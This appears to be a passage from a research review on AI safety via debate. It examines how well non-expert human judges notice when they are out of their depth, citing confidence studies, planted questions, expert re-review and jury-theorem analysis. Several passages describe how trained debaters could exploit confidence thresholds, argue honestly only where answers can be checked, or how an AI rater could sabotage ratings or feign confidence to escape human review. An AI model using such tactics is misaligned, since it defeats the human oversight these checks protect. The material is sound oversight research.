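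Koch also reviews a field experiment with almost a thousand students who practised mathematics over a term. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had it later scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that these students did not recognise that their performance had declined. A judge who has just read a clear explanation could make the same mistake and assume that they can assess it because they can follow it.

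However, more self-confidence is not always harmful. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch describes, people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate its output. But in a separate experiment, people who overrated their own competence rejected AI advice they should have accepted. Lowering every judge's confidence would therefore not solve the problem, because judges need to doubt themselves on the right questions.

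### Confidence after a debate

Debate might help judges recognize when they are out of their depth, because an opponent challenges each explanation as the judge reads it. In their study of unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser.

| Condition | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
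|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 58.2 | 67.9 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 57.4 | 73.4 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Judges became most confident in consultancy, where their accuracy did not improve. Ranking the two methods by judges' confidence alone would have put consultancy above debate.

Confidence was more useful for comparing verdicts within the debate condition. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who only read a debate with the pre-discussion verdicts of people who went on to discuss one. Accuracy was 61.3% across all these verdicts, 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts met the cut-off of 85.

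The percentages are consistent with a pool of about 217 people. If the pool was that size, 60 verdicts passed the highest cut-off and 45 of them were right. The remaining verdicts were right about 56% of the time, so the judges' doubts were informative. But with only 60 verdicts, the true accuracy of such confident verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 84%.

The result is evidence of sensitivity rather than calibration, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and a rating of 85 was not a claim to be right 85% of the time. If developers knew only whether each rating was above or below 85, sensitivity would be about 0.58, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people assessing a single model's answers.

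A quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong. That is a high error rate for a developer who wants to trust the verdicts that remain after filtering, and the filtering also discards many right ones. A stricter cut-off may not help much, since raising it from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point.

Confidence was also a poor guide to who held a misconception. In the main debate group, people who began with a false belief about the general topic were still right far less often after the debate than those who began with a true one. Yet they were slightly more confident on average, at 70 compared with 66. In a larger pool that included people from the discussion groups, those with true beliefs were more confident, but only by about three and a half points.

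Carro and colleagues also formed groups of three judges from the data and compared simple majority votes with votes weighted by the judges' confidence. Weighting raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, a gain of only two correct decisions across 72 groups.

A larger uncertainty is whether judges' confidence would still indicate accuracy if debaters were trained to win confident verdicts. The debaters in this study received no training, and nothing rewarded them for making judges feel sure. Suppose developers count only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. A false argument that mildly convinces 60 of 100 judges would then earn no wins, while one that completely convinces 30 would earn 30. Training would favour the second argument, and the errors that met the threshold would be the ones judges felt surest about.

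Debaters could do this in simple ways, such as writing longer explanations and sounding certain, where the rules allow it. Judges might not notice, since only 30% of participants in the detective-story experiment could say which side had used a rhetorical device. An honest opponent could try to keep the judge in doubt, but no experiment has yet shown whether non-expert judges' doubts stay informative under this kind of training.

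### A misunderstanding that nobody noticed

A confidence rating is even less useful when the judge has misunderstood the question. This happened in the OpenAI trial where a layperson chose the lying debater. The question was whether two classes of problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal.

BPP and PP both contain yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can answer using random coin tosses. For BPP, the algorithm must be right at least two thirds of the time, so repeating it and taking the majority answer soon makes errors very rare. For PP, it only has to be right more than half the time, and the margin can be so small that no practical number of repetitions would help. Most researchers think the classes differ. A layperson who overlooked the importance of that margin could easily conclude that the two definitions are equivalent.

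The debaters could point the judge to a short excerpt from a Wikipedia definition, but not to any page that answered the question. They wrote most of the debate without interacting much with the judge, because pauses and other reactions might have revealed who was lying. This also hid the judge's misunderstanding from the honest debater, and the judge had no reason to raise it.

The experimenters did not report how confident the judge was. But judges who misunderstand a question can follow every step of an argument and feel sure of the answer, because the argument fits the question they have in mind. Letting judges ask questions gives the honest debater a chance to notice the misunderstanding, so the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout the second trial. This works less well when judges ask only about what seems unclear to them, since a question they have misunderstood may seem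 clear.

### Decisive reviewers in an accounting system

If judges' own reports are unreliable, their behaviour might be a better guide. People who know a subject often decide quickly and seldom change their minds. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) looked for these signs in the records of their employer, Docyt, whose AI system sorts business transactions into accounting categories for human bookkeepers to confirm or correct. The records covered 541,621 reviews by 483 people over six months.

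Sinha and Pandey scored each reviewer's work for each client on three habits: taking a moderate amount of time, rarely reversing their own decisions, and making long runs of the same kind of decision. They treated a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. Among the cases where reviewers rarely reversed themselves, they compared two groups:

| Group | Reviewer-client pairs | Behaviour score | Corrections that stood |
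|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

Sinha and Pandey formed the groups by splitting reviewers at 85% on the measure in the last column, so the groups were bound to differ on it. The behaviour score is more informative, and it was higher for the reviewers whose corrections other people overturned. Working quickly and making few revisions did not distinguish expert reviewers from overconfident ones.

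Sinha and Pandey also split all the pairs by behaviour score, which avoids the circularity and gives a result in the same direction. Among high scorers, 68.8% of corrections stood, compared with 98.7% among low scorers. This may be because long runs of the same decision raise the score, so people who confirm nearly everything without checking can score highly.

The overconfident group's low figure of 5.2% may also be based on very few corrections. Across the whole system, 98.4% of corrections stood. If the 5.2% describes the group's corrections taken together, the group made at most about 2% of all corrections, or fewer than five per pair. The outcome measure can also miss errors, because a wrong correction counts as right if nobody looks at it again or if the next reviewer makes the same mistake.

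The share of corrections that stood did not visibly change with experience, staying between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week with a client to beyond the sixteenth. Sinha and Pandey conclude that good self-knowledge is a stable trait that people do not learn on the job. But the figures were so close to 100% that they left little room for improvement, and Sinha and Pandey note that ordinary work in this system did not give reviewers regular feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

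## Which checks can show that a judge is out of their depth?

Judges' confidence ratings and working habits are weak signs that they are out of their depth, so developers need checks that don't rely on judges noticing it themselves. Researchers have tried some of these checks on data labellers, peer reviewers and firearms examiners, but hardly any on people judging debates.

### Planted questions

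A planted question is a test item with a known answer that organisers slip into a judge's ordinary work without labelling it as a test. For a debate judge, it would be a full debate on a question the organisers can already answer and the judge cannot. The organisers can then tell if the verdict is wrong, and a wrong verdict given with high confidence suggests the judge did not realise they were out of their depth.

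Suppose a judge gets 60 planted questions right out of 60. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would do equally well about once in 22 attempts:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

At 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore rules out error rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. After n answers with no mistakes, the limit is roughly 3/n, so it would take about 300 correct answers to rule out an error rate above 1%. One mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

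If one debate in 20 uses a planted question, a judge has to give 1,200 verdicts to get through even 60 of them. That would take 200 hours at ten minutes per debate, the target OpenAI's researchers set for their physics debates.

The limit also applies only to questions like the planted ones. If a judge misunderstands a concept that matters in 1% of questions, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 planted questions will involve it. Debaters who have learned to steer disputes towards that concept could then mislead the judge far more often than the test suggests.

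### Choosing questions that test knowledge

Companies that pay people to label data have long used planted questions, which they call gold or golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They tested this on 90 people who compared AI responses. Some planted items were ordinary comparisons with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." Mistakes on the ordinary comparisons better predicted who did poorly on the remaining work than mistakes on the items with instructions.

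This method finds careless workers, but it could easily miss people who lack expertise. Liu and colleagues chose the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about, and on most datasets the model's choice matched people's more than 90% of the time, so a conscientious layperson would pass. To find judges who are out of their depth, organisers need questions that specialists agree on and laypeople often get wrong, like the puzzle about the melting ice cube.

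Such questions are expensive to write, and organisers cannot keep reusing a few of them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognise and flag gold questions that come from a small pool. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) adds that privacy and cost often leave real projects with no gold answers. AI debaters must not recognise planted debates either, or they might argue more honestly in them than in real ones.

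Firearms examination shows how much the choice of test questions matters. Examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, and courts often hear about their scores on commercial proficiency tests. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) report that error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less. But the tests tend to be easy, and the president of the main provider has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

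In 2023, the same provider gave about 280 examiners a harder test. They had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a sample, and none did. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. The other three came from a gun that left similar marks. Of the answers about those three, 19% were false matches, about half were "inconclusive", and only a third were correct. Excluding the inconclusive answers, 37% were wrong.

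The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its firearms examiners by planting whole mock cases among their real ones. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff outside the firearms section fire the guns, mark the bullets in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and package everything to look like a police submission. The center aims for these cases to make up about 5% of the workload. In 51 cases over five and a half years, the examiners made no false matches or false exclusions.

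However, they often gave no verdict. They answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time when two items came from different guns, compared with 31% when the items came from the same gun. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of these answers were reasonable. The equivalent for a debate judge would be an option to say "I can't tell". Organisers would then have to report how often judges used it, because a judge can avoid every error by never giving a verdict.

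### Planted errors

Organisers can also plant a mistake in an otherwise sound argument to see whether the judge finds it. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which editors added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found about three of the nine. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study with eight planted errors, in which nobody found more than five.

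These reviewers were supposed to know the field, so lack of expertise may not be why they missed so much. Organisers could look for the cause of a miss by going back to the judge and offering one remedy at a time. If the judge finds the problem with extra time alone, they were short of time. If they need to see a withheld document, they lacked information, and if they need a lesson on the concept, they lacked expertise.

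Convincing errors are hard to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure, produced subtler errors. Deletions would also suit tests of debate judges, since the judges in Ought's film-review experiment mostly went wrong by failing to notice missing evidence.

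A test that uses only planted errors can't show how often judges object to something sound, so a judge who rejected everything would catch every error and pass. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) avoided this problem by including both altered and sound scores. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's ratings of educational videos. The researchers had shifted some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. When asked how far they agreed with each score, the reviewers agreed less with an altered score than with a sound one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

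That is better than the sensitivity of people's confidence in the earlier experiments. However, Dong and colleagues had removed planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect. This was sensible for their purposes, but a test for expertise gaps would need to keep those errors.

Planted errors might also reveal lapses of attention. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that people auditing an AI system's actions may see almost only harmless ones and struggle to stay alert for the rare failure. It calls for ways to measure and reduce this problem, and for trials with auditors who don't know the code they are reviewing.

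### Experts re-judge a random sample

The organisers can instead pick a random sample of debates the judge has already decided and give them to specialists, who get more time and access to sources. These real debates include the kinds of dispute that trained debaters bring to the judge, which planted questions may leave out.

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts and 1% are wrong. If specialists review 500 at random, they can expect to find about five of the 100 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but the other 95 or so errors would remain. Organisers who mainly want to find cases where judges don't realise they are out of their depth could review a larger share of the confident verdicts, and correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

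Specialists make mistakes too. If they are also wrong 1% of the time, independently of the judge, the 500 reviews will produce about ten disagreements, and the specialist will be wrong in half of them. Like any comparison with specialists, the review will also miss errors that the specialists share with the judge.

The specialist should reach a conclusion before seeing the judge's verdict. Scurich and Albright criticise forensic laboratories in which the second examiner knows what the first concluded, because knowing it tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. They call for blind checks and for more research on how well even those work.

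### Changing the presentation

Debates between AI systems are easy to rerun, so organisers can test whether a verdict depends on who presented the arguments and how. They could swap the speaking order, have the debaters exchange sides, or replace technical terms with plain ones. Different judges from the same pool should see the two versions, because a judge who saw both would remember the first.

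Suppose the organisers do this for 100 questions, each with one right answer out of two, and the verdict changes on 30 of them. In each of those 30 pairs, one verdict must be wrong. That makes at least 30 wrong verdicts out of 200:

error rate ≥ ½ × share of verdicts that change

The minimum here is 15%, and nobody had to know a single right answer to calculate it.

Some verdicts would change even if the presentation stayed the same, because judges differ. To find out how many, the organisers can show the original version to a second set of judges. If 20 out of 100 verdicts still change, the new presentation probably accounts for only about ten of the 30 changes. The minimum error rate is still 15%, because a wrong verdict counts as an error whatever caused it.

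In the detective-story experiment, judges were less accurate when the true side spoke second. Running every story in both orders would have shown whether the speaking order or the stories themselves caused this.

Rewording an argument can also help identify why a judge is struggling. If the verdict changes when "displacement" is replaced with "the volume of water it pushes aside", the judge may just not have known the term. But rewording can accidentally add or remove information, so both debaters should confirm that the new version means the same thing.

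A judge with a fixed misconception will pass every one of these tests. A judge who thinks that odd numbers are prime will accept 27 as prime no matter who speaks first or how politely they argue. Stable verdicts are therefore much weaker evidence of competence than unstable verdicts are of incompetence.

There is little direct evidence on how human debate judges would do on such checks. UK AISI knows of no earlier experiments on how small changes affect oversight methods with human participants. The need for such checks is clearer for model judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier research in which language models favoured answers because of their position or length, even though their judgements agreed well with people's overall.

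### Asking the judge to explain and predict

Before giving a verdict, a judge could write down what they think the question means and which step in the argument decided their verdict. Both debaters would read this and could object. Doctors and nurses use a similar check, called teach-back, when they ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words.

Judges can test their understanding of a question by giving the debaters an example. This is the most obvious remedy for what went wrong in OpenAI's first computer science trial, where the layperson misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out. The second trial asked how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. According to the transcript in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the judge asked whether "x or y if not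 z" would count as a problem with three variables, and a debater confirmed that it would. If the judge had misunderstood, the example would have given the honest debater a chance to notice.

Explaining can also help people notice their own ignorance, as it did in the research on zips and toilets. But a judge can copy a debater's explanation without understanding it, whereas a prediction about a new case is harder to fake. After the debate about floating ice, the organisers might ask what happens to the water level in a small pool when someone in a boat drops a stone overboard. The level falls, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while it is in the boat but only its own volume once it sinks, and stone is denser than water. A judge who has only learned that "the water level stays the same" will probably get this wrong.

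Someone who guesses on a question with three possible answers has a one in three chance of being right. Their chance of guessing right on all three of three such questions is one in 27, or about 4%.

The organisers need to know the answers to these follow-up questions, which may take an expert. They can instead use questions that both debaters answer in the same way. Since one debater usually gains if the judge understands the concept, agreement between opponents is some evidence that the answer is right. This evidence is weaker when the debaters are copies of one model, because they may make the same mistake.

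Explanations can also raise false alarms, because some people can use a concept that they struggle to put into words. And a judge may understand the question but still accept a false premise. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a question that only asks for clarification does not count as evidence for a claim, because it has no known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. A good restatement likewise doesn't support the verdict, although it is evidence about the judge's understanding. No published experiment appears to have tested either restatements or predictions as a way to screen debate judges.

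### Comparing judges and allowing more time

When two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Organisers can therefore use disagreement between judges to find errors without knowing the answers, just as they can when a judge's verdict changes after a debate is reworded. Disagreement works best for finding random slips and errors judges make because they lack knowledge that other judges have.

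Agreement is much less informative. Suppose two judges each have a probability p of being right on a certain kind of question with two possible answers, and that chance alone determines which of them slips on a given question. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of questions. They also agree on 82% if a misconception makes each of them wrong 90% of the time. Their rate of agreement is the same whether their accuracy is p or 1 − p, so no amount of data on agreement can distinguish judges who are usually right from judges who are usually wrong.

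*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that majority votes can make weakly good judgement strong, but can also make weakly bad judgement worse. If each judge is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of 11 independent judges will be right only about 25% of the time.

Scurich and Albright object to tests that score each examiner against the group, and the 2023 firearms test shows why. The most common answer on the three difficult bullets was "inconclusive", so using it as the answer key would have counted against the third of examiners who were right. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes the same limitation in AI reviewers. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so combining them helped, but without planted errors nobody could tell which kinds they all missed.

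Judges with different training are less likely to share a misconception. Five philosophers may agree on a mistake about buoyancy that one plumber would have corrected. But organisers can't be sure they have chosen the right mix of training, because they don't know in advance what the misconception is.

Giving the same judge more time mainly tests whether they had too little of it. If the verdict changes after another hour, the original limit was probably too short, although the judge may have changed from right to wrong. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have understood the debate from the start, or may have spent the hour reasoning from the same false belief. Recchia and colleagues found that extra research can even make people more confident in a wrong answer.

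UK AISI's agenda leaves several related questions open:

- Does extra time improve people's judgements enough to make up for the smaller number they can give?
- Can people tell how much time a question deserves? In theory they should decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones, because more thought would not help with either.
- Does it help to pool several people's judgements, or to let people discuss a question before they rate an answer?
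- Should a judgement count for more when the person is confident, or when that person's confidence has been a good guide in the past?
- If people can question the stronger model, which questions best reveal whether it is right?
- When weaker AI systems advise the judge, do people ignore them too often or follow them too readily?

Experiments described earlier have begun to answer some of these. For example, weighting votes by confidence helped Carro and colleagues' groups only slightly. But most of this work measures whether accuracy improves. Few researchers have studied whether disagreement or a change of mind can identify the particular questions that are beyond a debate judge.

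### Letting a debater name the gap

A debater who is losing because of the judge's ignorance has good reason to find out what the judge doesn't know. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* already allows debaters to warn the judge about subtleties they might miss and biases that might mislead them. The rules could also let a debater propose a test of the judge's knowledge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might say that the judge thinks an object's size alone determines how much water it pushes aside. The organisers would then ask the judge whether the lighter or the heavier of two floating boxes of the same size pushes aside more water. The correct answer, found in any physics textbook, is the heavier one. If the judge chose wrongly, the organisers would discard the verdict.

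This check could be very efficient because it focuses on knowledge that could change the verdict, whereas planted questions might never touch on buoyancy. It can also directly reveal ignorance that the judge hasn't recognised, since the debater can ask for the test even when the judge feels no doubt.

The obvious problem is that any debater who expects to lose would ask for a test, in the hope of cancelling the verdict. A penalty for unsuccessful challenges would discourage this. Suppose that cancelling a lost debate saves a debater one point, that a failed challenge costs c points, and that p is the probability that the judge will fail the test. A challenge is worthwhile only if:

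p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point, debaters should ask for a test only when they think the judge is more likely than not to fail. With a penalty of four points, they would need to be at least 80% sure the judge will fail. A high penalty prevents nuisance challenges, but it also discourages debaters from raising a gap they only suspect.

Debaters might also pick an obscure question that has nothing to do with the verdict. To test for this, organisers could teach the judge the missing fact and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict stays the same, not knowing the fact probably didn't matter. But a false lesson can change the judge's mind too, so the lesson has to come from a textbook or another source that neither debater controls.

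The check works only if a debater knows what knowledge the judge lacks. It would not help if an argument were obfuscated and the honest debater couldn't say which concept would expose the flaw, or if both debaters shared a misconception. No published experiment appears to have tested the check, but it would be fairly simple to add to one like the OpenAI physics debates.

### Measuring the critic's advantage beforehand

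The remaining check tests the method before anyone relies on it. Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part audit, based on their finding that debate helped only when the critic knew more than the judge and the judge checked the criticism:

1. Give the judge a set of proposed answers whose correctness the organisers know, and measure how well the judge separates the right ones from the wrong ones without help. Do the same for the critic.
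2. Show the judge the criticisms, and record whether the judge verifies them or only summarises them.

The stronger model's criticism helped in only three of the five pairs of models, the ones where the critic was better than the judge. A more obvious measurement, comparing how well the stronger model checks answers with how well it produces them, would have been misleading, because the model was better at checking in all five pairs.

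In the successful pairs, judges who saw the criticism scored within three points of the critic. Auditing the critic could therefore give a rough idea of how accurate such a judge will become. The similar scores also suggest that the judge will repeat many of the critic's mistakes.

When a layperson judges a capable model, the first part of the audit would usually show little more than a large difference, so the second part is more useful. Organisers could ask judges to show their working and look in it for independent checks, as Elasky and colleagues did with the models' written reasoning. A judge who can only repeat the critic's words is probably out of their depth, even if their verdict is right.

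Organisers should also record what judges believe before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. Otherwise, judges could score well by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. The results that matter are therefore those for questions the judges could not answer beforehand.

Even if the audit works for people as well as models, it applies to a type of question as a whole and cannot identify the individual verdicts on which a judge is out of their depth.

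### From known answers to unknown ones

Planted questions and critic audits only work on questions whose answers somebody already knows. People who use them hope that a judge who does well on those questions will also do well where nobody knows the answer, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Questions with known answers are not a random sample, because somebody managed to settle them, often with a clear test or a fairly short argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls such tasks "crisp" and contrasts them with "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, which have no clear standard and on which experts may reasonably disagree. A judge who is excellent at finding a false step in a proof may still be poor at deciding whether ten experiments justify trusting an AI system.

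The firearms tests show that an error rate measured on one set of questions can be badly wrong for another set of the same kind. The profession, the task and the test provider were the same, but the error rate rose from about 1% to 19% when the bullets were harder to tell apart. Researchers could detect the difference only because the tests had known answers.

Training can widen the difference. If developers reward debaters for honesty in planted debates, the debaters may learn to be honest only about the kinds of question that developers can check. Irving suggests comparing judges with better-resourced teams. This would let developers check more questions, but not those beyond the teams' own knowledge.

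Changing the presentation, comparing judges and asking for restatements don't need an answer key, so developers can use these checks on any question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says such filters would be ideal for choosing judges, but that researchers at first need known answers to find out whether a filter works. For example, they could measure how often unstable verdicts are wrong in physics, law and medicine, on questions of increasing difficulty. If the relationship between instability and error stays the same across fields, relying on it in a field without known answers would be more reasonable. This would still be an extrapolation, and it would be weakest for the hardest questions.

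### The checks compared

| Check | Information gap | Expertise gap | Lack of time | Unrecognised ignorance | Outside expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted questions | Yes, if the judge lacks the same material as in real debates | Yes, for the concepts the questions cover | Yes, under the usual time limit | Yes, when a wrong verdict comes with high confidence | Yes, to supply the answers |
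| Expert review of a sample | Yes, if the experts see more than the judge did | Yes, unless the experts share the mistake | Yes, if the experts have longer | Yes, when a confident verdict is wrong | Yes |
| Changed presentation | Only if it makes verdicts change | Only if it makes verdicts change | Only if it makes verdicts change | Only if it makes verdicts change | No |
| Restating the question and deciding step | Sometimes, if the judge cannot point to evidence | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, for a misread question that a debater corrects | No |
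| Predicting a follow-up answer | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the judge is confident and wrong | Usually, unless both debaters agree on the answer |
| Comparing judges | If some judges have seen more | If some judges know more | If some judges have longer | Only if the judges don't share it | No |
| More time for the same judge | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| A debater names the gap | Yes, if the debater knows what is missing | Yes, if the debater can name the concept | No | Yes, if a debater has noticed it | Sometimes; a textbook may be enough |
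| Measuring the critic's advantage | Does not identify the cause | Suggests one, if the judge can't check criticism | Does not identify the cause | No, unless the judge also rates their confidence | Yes, to supply the answers |

Organisers without outside expertise can sometimes detect that judges don't realise they are out of their depth by changing how the arguments are presented, comparing judges' verdicts, or asking judges to restate the arguments. A debater can also point out what a judge is missing, provided that a textbook or the opponent confirms the answer. But if every judge holds the same misconception, and neither debater notices it or has a reason to mention it, the verdicts will be stable and unanimous, and none of these checks will reveal the problem.

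## What can be done when the judge lacks the knowledge?

A judge who is out of their depth can decline to give a verdict, which requires less of them than any other remedy. If somebody still needs an answer, the organisers can pass the question to someone else, pool several judges' verdicts, look for better judges or train the ones they have. For some questions, a computer can check the argument instead.

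### Giving no verdict

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. People deciding whether to act on an AI system's advice can usually wait and gather more evidence, which leaves them roughly where they would be without a powerful AI system. A driver whose brakes have failed, by contrast, must swerve left or right at once, however unsure they are. Sometimes people can also take a middle course that is reasonable whichever side of the dispute is right.

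The argument is strongest when an AI system proposes something new that nobody could undo. It is weaker when delay is harmful, as with a patient who needs treatment, or when the system is already running and doing nothing means letting it continue.

Abstaining can also be very expensive. Suppose that acting on a right verdict gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, acting beats doing nothing only when:

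p > L / (G + L)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, a verdict is worth acting on only if it has a more than 90% chance of being right. In Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar science, roughly the most confident quarter of verdicts were right 75% of the time. Acting on even these would be worthwhile only if a mistake did less than three times as much harm as a success did good. If mistakes did more harm than that, developers would have to set aside every verdict and would learn nothing from the debates.

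The rules also have to specify how a judge's abstention affects the debaters' scores. If it counts as a draw, a debater who expects to lose gains by confusing the judge. If it counts as a loss for both, confusing the judge no longer helps, but an honest debater loses whenever the question is too hard to explain.

### Passing the question to whoever is likelier to be right

A judge can pass questions they set aside to specialists, but there are rarely enough specialists. An AI system might take some of these questions if organisers can tell when it is more likely than a person to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

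The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences in answers from Google's Gemini models was accurate. Careful human raters had supplied the answer key. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that rating. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences, the researchers used the human majority rating instead.

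| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people rating the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences and the unassisted majority on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

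A more serious limitation is that people never saw the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences it did not pass to people. Jain and colleagues say that people should stay involved even if AI raters become more accurate, partly because an AI system might learn to sabotage the ratings. But such a system could also appear confident to avoid human review, so organisers would need to send people a random sample of the confident ratings as well.

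The researchers also compared nine kinds of AI assistance, each with a separate group of people. On the doubtful sentences, when the AI's own rating was right, people who saw only the search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the AI's rating was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people.

Other kinds of help made people rely too much on the AI, despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and its ratings, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had got right. But on the sentences it had got wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing the AI's overall rating with a confidence score had a similar effect, even without the reasoning.

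One group saw two AI cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, much like a one-round debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided people, even when its original rating was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored both cases. People who saw only the evidence did significantly better. This is a poor result for debate, although neither side could respond to the other.

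As with the hidden stories, plain evidence might help less when the judge lacks expertise. These raters were checking factual sentences and could search the web, so a good quotation was often enough.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Organisers can also put the same debate before several judges and take the majority verdict. The Marquis de Condorcet made the mathematical case for this in 1785. If each judge has the same probability of being right, that probability is above 50%, and the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. It falls towards zero if each judge is right less than half the time.

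The first two columns of results below show one case where judges' accuracy is above 50% and one where it is below. In the last column, judges are again right 60% of the time on average, but some debates mislead them all. Each judge is right 70% of the time in three quarters of debates and 30% of the time in the rest.

| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 60% on average, but a quarter of debates mislead everyone |
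|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

If judges tend to err on the same debates, adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 75%, because a large panel will nearly always be wrong about the misleading debates.

Keeping the judges apart does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if something affects them all, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a hot room. Judges of the same debate read the same arguments, so if one of them accepts a false argument, the others probably find it convincing too.

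Applying the theorem separately to each kind of debate does not make it hold for the misleading ones. Judges' mistakes might well be independent among debates that are equally misleading, but in the misleading ones each judge is right less than half the time, which violates the theorem's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and says that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both. Larger groups can still do better than smaller ones if judges are competent more often than not, but they will not become infallible. Debaters who train to win also have a reason to make misleading debates more common.

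### How much a panel's votes are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far shared errors reduce the value of a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

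effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The panel of nine model judges, with a correlation of 0.391, was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other question sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

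*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Combining judges with very different errors might help more, but organisers would have to know which questions each judge gets wrong.

People may share fewer errors than models do. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the equivalent figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But the answer key was a majority vote, so a mistake most people made would have counted as correct. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about misconceptions that most judges share.

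### Voting and discussion after a debate

In the groups of three that Carro and colleagues formed, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These figures compare votes before a debate with votes after it, so most of the gain comes from the debate. The same people's individual verdicts were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 67% of the time:

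3 × 0.613² − 2 × 0.613³ ≈ 0.67

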